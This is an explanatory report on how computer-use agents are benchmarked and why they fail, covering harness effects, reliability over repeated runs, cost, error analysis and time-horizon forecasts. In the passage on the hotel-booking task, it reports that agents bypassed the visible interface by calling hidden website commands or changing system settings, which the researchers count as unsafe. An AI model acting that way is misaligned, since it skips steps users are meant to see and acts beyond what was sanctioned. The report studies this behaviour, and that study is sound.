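After setting aside the wrong and unclear verdicts, Dong and colleagues had 122 genuine failures. They classified each by the earliest mistake that made the run fail:

| Type of failure | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Checking results and responding to feedback | 48 | 39.3% |
| Planning and following the instruction | 43 | 35.2% |
| Carrying out actions, including grounding | 17 | 13.9% |
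| Other or unclear | 14 | 11.5% |

The most common type of failure, with 36 runs, was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results". Clicking in the wrong place caused only nine failures.

These categories are less certain than the verdicts. The two models agreed on the verdict in 92.7% of runs but agreed only moderately on the cause. When an agent keeps clicking the same button, it can be hard to tell whether it failed to notice that nothing happened or noticed but had nothing else to try.

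### The same model in three harnesses

Even when tasks are graded correctly, the score reflects both the model and its harness. Fu, Fu and colleagues (2026) show in *MacAgentBench* how much the harness can contribute. Their benchmark has 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, with a limit of 50 steps per task. They ran several models in three harnesses. The simplest allows only screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The second, Agent S3, divides the work among several agents. The third, OpenClaw, provides a shell, Apple's scripting language and a library of "skills" (ready-made recipes for particular jobs).

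Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of the tasks with screen control alone and 73.7% in OpenClaw. The table separates tasks that OpenClaw's recipes cover from those they don't, and leaves out unclear cases.

| Model and tasks | Screen control | Agent S3 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, all tasks | 39.2% | 66.9% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with recipes | 55.9% | 84.3% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, without recipes | 16.2% | 48.8% | 45.6% |
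| GPT-5.4, all tasks | 58.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4, with recipes | 67.6% | 72.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4, without recipes | 45.6% | 41.9% | 33.8% |

The choice of harness decides which model looks better. GPT-5.4 leads by 19 points with screen control alone and trails by 13 in OpenClaw.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the recipes account for most of OpenClaw's advantage. GPT-5.4's results fit this conclusion, since it gained about 10 points over screen control on tasks with recipes and lost about 12 on the others. The recipes also explain why Claude did better in OpenClaw than in Agent S3. They explain Claude's rise from 39.2% to 73.7% less well, because it gained 29 points even on tasks without recipes. Access to the shell may explain much of that gain. The tasks with recipes are also different from the tasks without them, so a cleaner test would run the same tasks with and without recipes.

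The same harness can raise a model's score at one level of reasoning effort and lower it at another. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 50 OSWorld tasks, both through OpenAI's API and in the Codex harness. When the model reasoned only briefly, it scored 61.8% through the API and 75.6% in Codex. At medium effort, it scored 75.6% through the API and 67.6% in Codex.

Some differences between harnesses are bugs. Aggarwal and colleagues built a small program that records which clicks and keys reach the desktop. A harness for Gemini scrolled up when the model's command was to scroll down, and typed the name of the F5 key instead of pressing it. A common method of sending input typed ">" when the model had specified "<". Someone who read only the model's output would blame the model or be unable to explain the result. Sending a list of known actions through the harness before a benchmark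 run is an easy way to find such faults.

### Success on repeated attempts

In its best setup, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, MacAgentBench's success rate was 73.7%. That could mean that the agent has roughly a three-in-four chance on any task, or that it nearly always does some tasks and nearly never does others. Four attempts at each task help to distinguish the two:

| Result in four attempts | Observed | If every task had an independent 73.7% chance |
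|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 85.2% | $1 - 0.263^4 = 99.5\%$ |
| Four successes | 58.6% | $0.737^4 = 29.5\%$ |

The agent's success depended heavily on the task. It solved 58.6% of tasks on every attempt, 14.8% on none, and the remaining 26.6% on some. In that last group, about 57% of its attempts succeeded. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have solved almost all of them at least once but fewer than a third every time.

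Running the agent again after a failure has a good chance of helping on tasks it solves sometimes, but is unlikely to help on tasks it never solves. Passing a task four times in a row is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 90% chance of success on each attempt would do so 66% of the time.

The agent probably attempted four variants of each task, rather than the same task four times. Fu and colleagues made their 676 tasks by writing four variants of each of 169 originals, changing the wording and details such as file names, and the percentages match 144 and 99 out of 169. If so, the results reflect both how well the agent handles such changes and random variation between runs.

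*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) measures separately whether an agent can complete a type of task at least once and whether it can do so every time. An office worker who files a similar report every week needs an agent that can handle different dates and names. In the paper's tests on business software, agents that worked through a set of prepared tools succeeded in at least one of ten varied instances for 33% to 55% of task types. They did not succeed in all ten instances for any task type.

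For exact repeats, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran GPT-5 in Agent S3 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. To estimate the chance of $k$ successes in a row from $n$ runs, they use

$$\text{repeated success} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $c$ is the number of runs in which the agent solved the task. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. If an agent solves a task in 7 of 10 runs, there are 120 ways to choose three runs and 35 of them contain only successes, so the estimate for three in a row is 29%.

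Removing the randomness from a model's choice of words did not reliably make agents more consistent. When three smaller models always chose the most likely next word, the share of tasks solved three times out of three rose for two of them (from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%) but fell for the third (from 22.2% to 16.6%). Clearer instructions raised the share for all three of the stronger models tested, including GPT-5, which went from 45.4% to 57.6%. When an instruction has two reasonable readings, an agent may choose different ones on different attempts.

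A steady overall score can hide a lot of this variation. *ComponentBench* (2026) reports two runs of GPT-5 mini on the same 278 tasks. The model scored 52.5% both times, but 24 tasks changed from pass to fail and 24 from fail to pass. A developer who studied only the failures from the first run would spend time on 24 tasks that the agent passed in the second.

Newer agents can be much more consistent, at least on short tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 OSWorld tasks. It fully solved 42 tasks every time, two four times, and six never, so extra attempts added almost nothing. The six tasks it never fully solved are the first place to look for faulty verifiers, since an agent this consistent may be failing them for the same reason each time.

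Repeated runs also do not reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing on a small number of tasks. Astra completed an average of 87.2% of 50 tasks over five runs. Although those runs provide 250 results, the standard error from having only 50 tasks is still nearly 5 points.

### Steps, minutes and dollars

Speed needs its own measure, because success rates under generous time limits like Terminal-Bench's don't reflect it. In 2025 many agents were too slow to be useful. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) describe one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which they expect a typical user to do in under 30 seconds.

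When Agent S2, then a leading open-source agent, ran 37 OSWorld tasks, calls to the model for planning and for reviewing the previous action took up 75% to 94% of the time, depending on the application. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because the harness sent the model a growing history of the task at every step.

Two graduate students also worked out the steps a person would need for all 369 OSWorld tasks. This gives a score that rewards efficiency:

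$$\text{efficiency score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i \times \frac{\text{human steps}_i}{\text{agent steps}_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the agent completed task $i$ and 0 if it failed. An agent that completes a ten-step task in 20 steps gets half credit. UI-TARS-1.5 had the highest success rate of the 16 agents, 42.5%, but its efficiency score was 23.7%. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of tasks and had an efficiency score of 28.2%. The leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

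Step counts are an imperfect measure of time, since a model can think for two seconds or two minutes before a click. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* therefore introduces a platform, cua-speedrun, that runs every agent on the same kind of virtual machine. The clock starts when the agent gets its instruction and stops when the agent finishes or reaches a limit. The table shows results on 50 OSWorld tasks and 52 OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The scores are partial scores, and the times and costs are averages that include failed attempts.

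| Agent and reasoning effort | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 15 min | $6.34 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 | 52.1% | 23 min | $10.01 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 min | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 |
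| Kimi K3, maximum | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 | 28.5% | 80 min | $5.63 |

A buyer with long jobs would choose poorly by relying on the OSWorld columns. On the short tasks, the scores fall within 4 points of each other while the times differ by a factor of five, so Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort looks like the best choice. On the long tasks, it scores about half as much as GPT-6 Astra.

Small differences in the OSWorld scores mean little. Aggarwal and colleagues chose the 50 tasks to represent the 295 that don't need live websites, then tested how well tasks chosen this way predict the full score of a model not used to choose them. The average error was 2.2 points with 50 tasks but more than 4 points with 49 or 51, so the lower error was probably due to chance.

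Their timings also show why evaluators should time the whole task. Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 492 seconds per task at low reasoning effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work. In another test, the team cut the time the computer spent on GPT-6 Astra's actions and screenshots from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3. The total time rose from 90 seconds to 99 because screenshots now arrived before the programs had finished responding, so the agent had to wait and look again.

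### A checklist for reading a score

1. Find out how many tasks an agent could complete without the skill in question, and ask for a separate score on the rest.
2. Record the release of the tasks and identify those that depend on live websites.
3. Review random samples of both failed and passed runs, with screenshots.
4. Give the verifier empty, unfinished and slightly wrong work, and confirm that it rejects all of it.
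5. Compare models in the same harness, note any ready-made recipes, and test the harness with known clicks and keys.
6. Run each task several times, and report the share solved every time next to the average.
7. Report the time and cost per task, including failed attempts, on tasks about as long as the intended work.

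## Finding out why agents fail

*WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks on Windows, points out that success rates don't show why agents fail. A developer has to look at an agent's runs to learn which weakness to fix.

### How an error analysis works

Once the analyst has confirmed that the verifier was right to fail the run, the work has four steps:

1. Read the whole run, including the screenshots, the actions and any reasoning the model wrote down.
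2. Find the first decisive error, the earliest mistake from which the agent never recovered.
3. Assign that error to a category, such as grounding or planning.
4. Have a second judge do the same independently, and measure how often the two agree.

Suppose an agent enters a wrong amount at step 40 and corrects it, overlooks an email with a new budget at step 90, and submits the form at step 200. The decisive error is overlooking the email, because the first mistake did no harm and the submission only made the failure visible.

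In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew on benchmarks of mathematical reasoning that look for the first wrong step in a solution. This approach is harder to apply to computer tasks because they often have several good routes to the goal. The researchers therefore divided each task into subgoals and asked, for every step, which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

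Raw agreement between judges can be misleading when one answer is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two judges each blame planning for 80% of failures and clicking for 20%, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of failures by chance. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only 0.69.

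Human annotators in OSWorld-Pro agreed closely on narrow questions, with a kappa of 0.99 on which subgoal a step was aimed at, 0.94 on completion, 0.87 on progress and 0.85 on whether the subgoal was possible. The audit of 150 failed runs showed that judges find it harder to agree on why a whole run failed.

Such work took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours for each OSWorld-Pro task, so Wang and colleagues also tested language models as judges. GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the runs for about $250 and correctly determined whether subgoals were complete in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It was much worse at recognising progress, scoring 74.7 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 94.1 for people. It also seldom recognised that a subgoal was impossible.

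### Why tagging tasks is not enough

A cheaper approach is to tag each task with the difficulties it contains and compare average scores. *OSWorld 2.0* uses ten such tags, including conflicting information and content that moves on the screen. But an agent can fail a task before it reaches the tagged difficulty, or find a way around it. The researchers therefore read the runs of three models and gave each pairing of a run and a tag one of three labels:

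| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Handled | The agent reached the difficulty and dealt with it | Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that a visa applicant's funds were $6,000 short and asked for a new certificate. It still lost marks, because of a grading fault. |
| Blocked | The agent reached the difficulty and failed because of it | MiniMax M3 identified a set of job applicants but delivered only one of their CVs. |
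| Untested | The agent never reached the difficulty, failed for another reason or took a shortcut | GPT-5.5 passed a task built on Chrome's dinosaur game by running a script that read the picture and sent the key presses. |

The shortcuts matter most in tasks with moving content, of which there are only six. GPT-5.5 completed three of them and Opus 4.7 completed two, but at least two of GPT-5.5's successes seem to have come from scripts that avoided the timing problem. Its higher score therefore may not mean that it is better at timing its actions.

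### From misclicks to lost information

In 2024 XLANG Lab examined 550 failed runs of the original OSWorld and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. A run could contain a misclick and fail for another reason, and the lab did not report how often that happened, so the figure doesn't show how many failures misclicks caused. The sample came from several experimental settings, and the lab presented the result as describing agents based on GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images.

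Misclicks were still a serious problem. The agents often wrote a sensible plan and then clicked in the wrong place, which could open an unrelated program they couldn't exit. With a limit of 15 steps, a few misclicks could use up the run. In another test, XLANG Lab took 28 tasks on which GPT-4V succeeded about half the time, then moved the windows, shrank them or cluttered the screen. The success rate fell by roughly 60% to 80%.

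The diagnosis had changed by 2026, when *OSWorld 2.0* reported that agents mostly failed because they forgot requirements such as a file format, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, or submitted work without checking it properly. It attributed few failures to an inability to click or write code. On the reimbursement claim, one agent worked for 493 steps and submitted the report, but it scored 76% because it entered the wrong location for a daily allowance and left out some of the evidence.

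The change from 2024 is partly due to the tasks. An agent that gets stuck after a few clicks doesn't run long enough to forget what it read 300 steps earlier.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour of four models from reports on their runs, and people checked the labels. One run can have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%. Three of the models are shown here:

| Behaviour found in the run | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | MiniMax M3 |
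|---|---|---|---|
| Final result plausible but not exactly right | 84% | 85% | 95% |
| Stopped too early or without enough checking | 80% | 83% | 75% |
| Repeated retries that led nowhere | 91% | 56% | 95% |
| Drifted from the plan or the goal | 54% | 48% | 81% |
| Misread or missed something on the screen | 46% | 20% | 61% |
| Possible fault in the grading or environment | 40% | 43% | 31% |

The last row is a reason to treat all the others with caution, because in a large minority of runs something other than the agent may have contributed to the lost marks.

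The researchers also divided the runs into stretches of five steps and classified what the agent was doing in each. Every model spent less than 7% of its activity on recovering from and repairing errors, which the researchers consider a major opportunity for improvement. However, the figure excludes verification, which took up another 9.8% on average, and there is no human figure for comparison. A careful worker who made few mistakes would also spend little time on repairs. Stronger evidence for the researchers' view is that the agents did so little repair work when so many of their results were almost right.

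### Three failures in detail

In the purchase order task, a manager sends changes to the buying rules through the chat program while the agent is filling in an order form. Each message appears briefly in a corner of the screen, and the agent has to work out which of its earlier entries are now wrong.

Three models failed this task in different ways. Opus 4.7 preserved the structure of the form but missed a late approval for a request involving Salesforce, a sales program. GPT-5.5 edited the code inside the spreadsheet file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding new ones. MiniMax M3 missed the late approval and also changed the protected row. The task's tag for changing requirements explains Opus 4.7's failure well, but GPT-5.5 would probably have failed for overwriting the row even if the requirements had never changed.

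In one run of the hotel-booking task, a pop-up advertisement drifted around the screen. It was at the upper right in the first screenshot, the lower left in the second and the middle right in the third. Each time, the agent correctly identified the close button but clicked where it had been in the screenshot. If a pop-up moves 50 pixels a second and the agent takes five seconds to respond, the click will miss by 250 pixels, and by more if the agent thinks for longer.

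*OSWorld 2.0* describes this as a structural limit of agents that work from separate screenshots. That is too strong, because Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout page. GPT-5.5 also got there, with full marks, but it did so by searching the website's code for an internal command that opens the checkout and calling it directly. The researchers count this as unsafe because such a command may skip steps that the user is supposed to see. They found that GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of the 108 tasks and Opus 4.7 in 45, most often by changing system settings.

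The third task gives the agent a drawing of a support bracket and asks for an accurate 3D model in FreeCAD. One agent read the sizes and positions of the holes, wrote a script to build the part, and revised it twice after comparing the result with a reference picture. The finished model looked right but scored 35%. The overall dimensions and most of the holes were correct, but the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the U-shaped slots were wrong.

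The agent checked its work before stopping, but only by looking at the model and confirming that the file existed. Measuring the cylinder and comparing the result with the drawing could have exposed the error. This case also shows why judges disagree about categories, since one could reasonably blame the agent's reading of the drawing, its knowledge of mechanical design or its choice of check.

### How far agents get before they fail

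The 305 tasks in OSWorld-Pro average 9.2 subgoals each, which the agent has to complete in order. Some tasks use uncommon programs, some require at least four applications, and others run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. The table leaves out subgoals that human annotators judged impossible.

| Model | Tasks completed | Subgoals completed | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves that made progress |
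|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 91.0% | 86.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 88.0% | 44.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 55.1% | 78.2% | 72.4% | 53.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 38.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 24.2% |

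The first five models are practically tied on tasks completed, since the standard error is about 2.4 points, but they differ in how far they got in the tasks they failed. Opus 5 missed 14.4% of its subgoals, all of them in the 24.3% of tasks that it failed. If tasks have similar numbers of subgoals, it missed about 59% of the subgoals in those tasks (14.4 ÷ 24.3), compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 therefore tended to get stuck early and GPT-5.6 Sol nearer the end.

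The judge may have contributed to this difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol graded every run, including its own. Wang and colleagues were reassured that four models completed more tasks than Sol. On subgoals, though, GPT-5.6 models had the three highest scores. That may reflect real ability, but having another company's model regrade a sample would be a useful check.

The figures for clicks can also mislead, because an accurate click makes no progress if the agent chose the wrong menu. For MiniMax M3, at least, Wang and colleagues examined the runs and found that the model did miss its targets, for example by repeatedly failing to hit the button that closes a window. The same model scores 75.2% on the original OSWorld, where many tasks need little clicking. Drags remain unreliable for several stronger models, although the rate of progress for drags rose from 41.0% to 74.3% between Opus 4.7 and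 Opus 4.8.

A success rate would not show some kinds of inefficiency. In one run, Opus 5 spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its current subgoal. Agents also differ in how soon they abandon an impossible subgoal, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each one, compared with 39.8 for Sonnet 5 and 80.7 for MiniMax M3.

### Understanding what changed on the screen

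An agent can fix a mistake only if it notices that the screen is not as it should be. Desktop-Delta Bench tests part of this skill without running an agent. Pillai and colleagues asked models to put three screenshots from one recording in order. They also made 105 sets in which one screenshot came from a different recording, to imitate an agent that looks at the wrong window or an old version of a file. They did not warn the models that a screenshot might not belong.

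Claude Opus 4.8 identified the intruder in 97.1% of these sets but gave a fully correct answer in only 51.4%. Once it had found the intruder, it had only two screenshots left to order, and it ordered them correctly about 53% of the time (51.4 ÷ 97.1), compared with 50% for guessing. Telling models what the task was helped them find the intruder but not order the rest, and more reasoning made little difference.

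Keyboard shortcuts were especially hard to recognise. Shown the screen before and after a shortcut, the best model named the exact keys 46.4% of the time. A shortcut such as Ctrl+C may not visibly change the screen.

These tests are harder in one respect than an agent's normal work, because a working agent knows which action it has just taken and sees its screenshots in order. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an agent will misjudge its own progress. The results do suggest that agents should keep a written record of what they have done instead of reconstructing it from old screenshots.

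### Long failures on the command line

Shell agents also tend to keep going when they are lost. Chu and colleagues found that failed attempts on TerminalWorld used 3.3 times as many tokens as successful ones and took 1.4 times as long. Failures made up 43% of attempts but 63% of the cost. The researchers attribute this to agents exploring without a good plan or a rule for when to stop.

Those figures come from the Terminus 2 harness. Results from other harnesses show a weaker pattern or none:

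| Model and harness | Tokens per successful attempt | Tokens per failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2 | 76,000 | 1,068,000 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 464,000 | 416,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Terminus 2 | 139,000 | 481,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 572,000 | 816,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 417,000 | 403,000 |

GPT-5.5's failures used 14 times as many tokens as its successes in Terminus 2, but slightly fewer than its successes in Codex. This suggests that long, fruitless exploration depends partly on the harness as well as the model. Harder tasks also take more tokens whether or not the agent succeeds, so failures would tend to use more tokens even if every agent stopped at a sensible point. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task would separate the effect of task difficulty from that of fruitless exploration.

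The number of commands in the human solution predicted difficulty better than the time the human took. Agents passed 51.0% of tasks that needed at most five commands, even when the original recording lasted more than three minutes, perhaps because a program took a long time to run. They passed only 25.0% of tasks that needed more than 20 commands but took a person less than a minute.

Many failed agents also never tried the specialised tool that the human had used. The containers in the main comparison had no internet access, so an agent that didn't know a tool could not look it up online. Internet access might prevent some of these failures.

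### Is basic operation solved?

The claim that agents no longer struggle with basic operation is well supported for ordinary clicks by the strongest models. In OSWorld-Pro, between 85% and 93% of clicks by the Claude and GPT-5.6 models made progress, and an agent that misses a button can usually try again. Misclicks were also a minor cause of failure in the audit of 150 runs.

It holds up less well for *OSWorld 2.0*, the source of the claim. The researchers concluded that the lowest scores came from tasks with hidden or changing information. Their average partial scores point at least as much to visual work and timing, especially for Opus 4.7:

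| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving content | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |
| Following a tutorial | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Precise layout or geometry | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Requirements that change during the task | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Conflicting information | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| Facts missing from the instruction | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
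| Keeping track of many items | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| All tasks | 108 | 49.5% | 49.5% |

These averages have the same weakness as all tags, and most of the differences are small. Still, Opus 4.7 did better than its overall average on two of the four kinds of tasks with hidden or changing information, and worse on every kind of visual task.

GPT-5.5 had visual problems in only 20% of its runs, but it made substantial use of the mouse and menus in only 27%, compared with 81% for Opus 4.7. Its low rate of visual problems may partly reflect having fewer chances to misclick, and it may struggle with programs that can only be operated through the mouse and menus.

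Video tasks require an agent both to operate a program and to understand its contents. In one task, an agent had to put black boxes over every giant spider in a video game clip. It chose a suitable tool and kept the clip's length and frame rate, but at around 8.5 seconds it covered the right side of the picture while the spider was on the left. Agents that have to recreate an edited video usually extract still frames, which show what appears but not how quickly one scene fades into the next.

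Some models also do worse on unfamiliar desktops. In OSWorld-Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 82.1% of the tasks with uncommon applications but 60.8% of the tasks on unusual Linux versions and desktops. For MiniMax M3, the figures were 40.2% and 10.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unusual systems, so the tasks themselves were probably not much harder.

The best models can still fail because they have trouble dragging, reacting in time or producing exact geometry, but rarely because they can't click a stationary button in a familiar program. An evaluator can test an explanation for a failure by changing one thing and running the task again. If an agent books the hotel once the pop-up stops moving, timing was the obstacle. If it still fills in the purchase order wrongly when it has all the manager's messages from the start, missed updates were not the whole problem.

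## Converting scores into task lengths and extrapolating them

Success rates are hard to extrapolate because they cannot exceed 100%. The best reported score on OSWorld rose from 38% in January 2025 to over 83% in May 2026, and a straight line through those two points passes 100% before the end of 2026. Success rates are also hard to compare across benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, completed 83.5% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified but only 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0. METR's time horizon avoids both problems by expressing an agent's ability as a task length, which has no upper limit and, in principle, means the same thing on any benchmark.

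### The time-horizon formula

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need for it, that the agent completes half the time. If $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes people time $t$, and $h$ is the agent's horizon, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. With $\beta = 0.6$, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

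The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, even where the overall chance is 50%. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

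METR has results for each of its own software tasks, so it can estimate both $h$ and $\beta$. Most published benchmarks give only an overall percentage, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* assumes a slope $\beta$ of 0.6, the average on the software tasks, and finds the horizon $h$ at which the formula's average prediction equals the published score. On the software tasks, this shortcut usually gave horizons within 25% of those from the full method.

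METR also adjusts for human failures. OSWorld's tasks take people about two minutes, but only 72.36% of attempts succeeded. METR therefore uses 2 ÷ 0.7236, or about 2.8 minutes, which is the expected total time if people tried a task one after another until someone finished it.

The formula only works if longer tasks are harder for agents. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos lasting 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating that slight decline gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes. This is a poor measure of the model's ability, because a question about a long video may need no more steps than one about a short video. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if $\beta$ is below 0.25 for more than half the models.

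### Nine benchmarks compared

In July 2025 METR used this method to test whether the rapid growth in task lengths it had measured in software was unusual. It chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many leading agents and some information on how long the tasks take humans.

| Kind of task | Horizon of the best agents | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
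| Computer use (OSWorld and WebArena) | 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly 2 minutes | Similar |
| Driving without human intervention (Tesla) | Estimated by a different method | About 20 months |

Computer use was therefore far behind but improving about as fast. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, or almost two years at four months per doubling, which matches METR's estimate of the lag.

METR suggested that inaccurate clicking might explain agents' short horizon on OSWorld, but noted that this might not account for their equally poor results on WebArena, where they could read a page's structure as text. METR was much less certain about OSWorld than about the software benchmarks. It had no separate scores for short and long OSWorld tasks, so it could not check how steeply success fell as tasks got longer. With so few short-horizon skills in the comparison, it also couldn't tell whether such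 skills usually catch up or stagnate.

The gap between computer-use and software horizons remained at the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 66.0% on OSWorld-Verified in the Agent S3 framework with one attempt per task. If every task is assumed to be 2.8 minutes long, that score gives a horizon of 6 minutes. METR estimates the same model's software horizon at 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729), about 53 times as long.

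### How fast software horizons are growing

Horizons for software matter here because they supply the best-measured doubling times. METR revised them after expanding its collection from 170 tasks to 228:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new figure for the whole period relies on old estimates for the earliest models, so the lower rows are the better comparison. Although the models had not changed, the change in the test lowered METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised its estimate for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214. Lower early values and higher recent ones make the trend line steeper. A forecaster who used the new doubling time would therefore expect models to reach any given horizon in about a fifth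 less time.

METR is also running out of long tasks. The new collection has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, and METR has measured human times for only five of them. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results, it warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### A worked example for computer use

The following calculation is an illustration, not a published estimate. It treats all the tasks in a benchmark as equally long, so that the formula can be solved directly:

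$$h = t \times 2^{\,\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta}$$

For Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, the odds of success are 0.206 ÷ 0.794 = 0.26, and their natural logarithm is −1.35. Dividing by 0.6 gives −2.25, so the horizon is the typical task length of 96 minutes halved 2.25 times, or about 20 minutes. The table also includes scores on the older benchmark for Opus 4.8 and for Operator, an agent OpenAI released in January 2025.

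| Agent | Benchmark | Success rate | Task length | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | OSWorld | 38% | 2.8 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld-Verified | 83.5% | 2.8 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OSWorld 2.0 | 20.6% | 96 minutes | 20 minutes |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, about 16 months after Operator's release. The horizon grew from 1.6 to 18 minutes over that period, which is 3.5 doublings, or one about every 4.6 months. At this rate, it would take another 2.4 doublings, or 11 months, to reach 96 minutes in late April 2027. The best agents should then complete about half of OSWorld 2.0's tasks.

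The two estimates for Opus 4.8 agree closely even though the tasks in one benchmark are 34 times as long as those in the other, but the agreement is partly luck. The same calculation for MiniMax M3 gives 10 minutes from its 75.2% on OSWorld and 3 minutes from its 4.6% on OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0's tasks also range from a few minutes to six hours, and roughly accounting for that range lowers Opus 4.8's horizon on that benchmark from 20 minutes to about 15.

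### Rerunning it with newer scores

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, two months after the card for Opus 4.8. Opus 5 has two entries on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for *OSWorld 2.0*. It also has a success rate in an Anthropic table that the AI company Vellum reproduces.

| Success rate of Opus 5 | Source | Horizon | Doubling time since Operator | Horizon reaches 96 minutes |
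|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31.4% | Snorkel AI, second entry | 39 minutes | 3.9 months | December 2026 |
| 39.6% | Anthropic | 59 minutes | 3.5 months | October 2026 |
| 44.3% | Snorkel AI, first entry | 74 minutes | 3.3 months | September 2026 |

All three dates are earlier than April 2027, and two have already passed. As of early December, no agent on Snorkel AI's leaderboard had reached 50%. The leaderboard has no entry for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so this doesn't refute the trend, but it does show how much the forecast depends on which run of a single model the forecaster picks.

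Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 are also too close together to define a trend on their own. They imply a doubling time of one or two months, depending on the score used for Opus 5.

A better comparison keeps the developer and the release of the tasks fixed. On the August release, Anthropic's success rates were 36.1% for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, and 41.7% for Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated September 1. The horizon rises from 50 to 65 minutes in under three months, which implies a doubling time of about seven months. But the 5.6-point gain is close to the standard error of a single score on 108 tasks, so the horizon's true growth rate could be much higher or close to zero.

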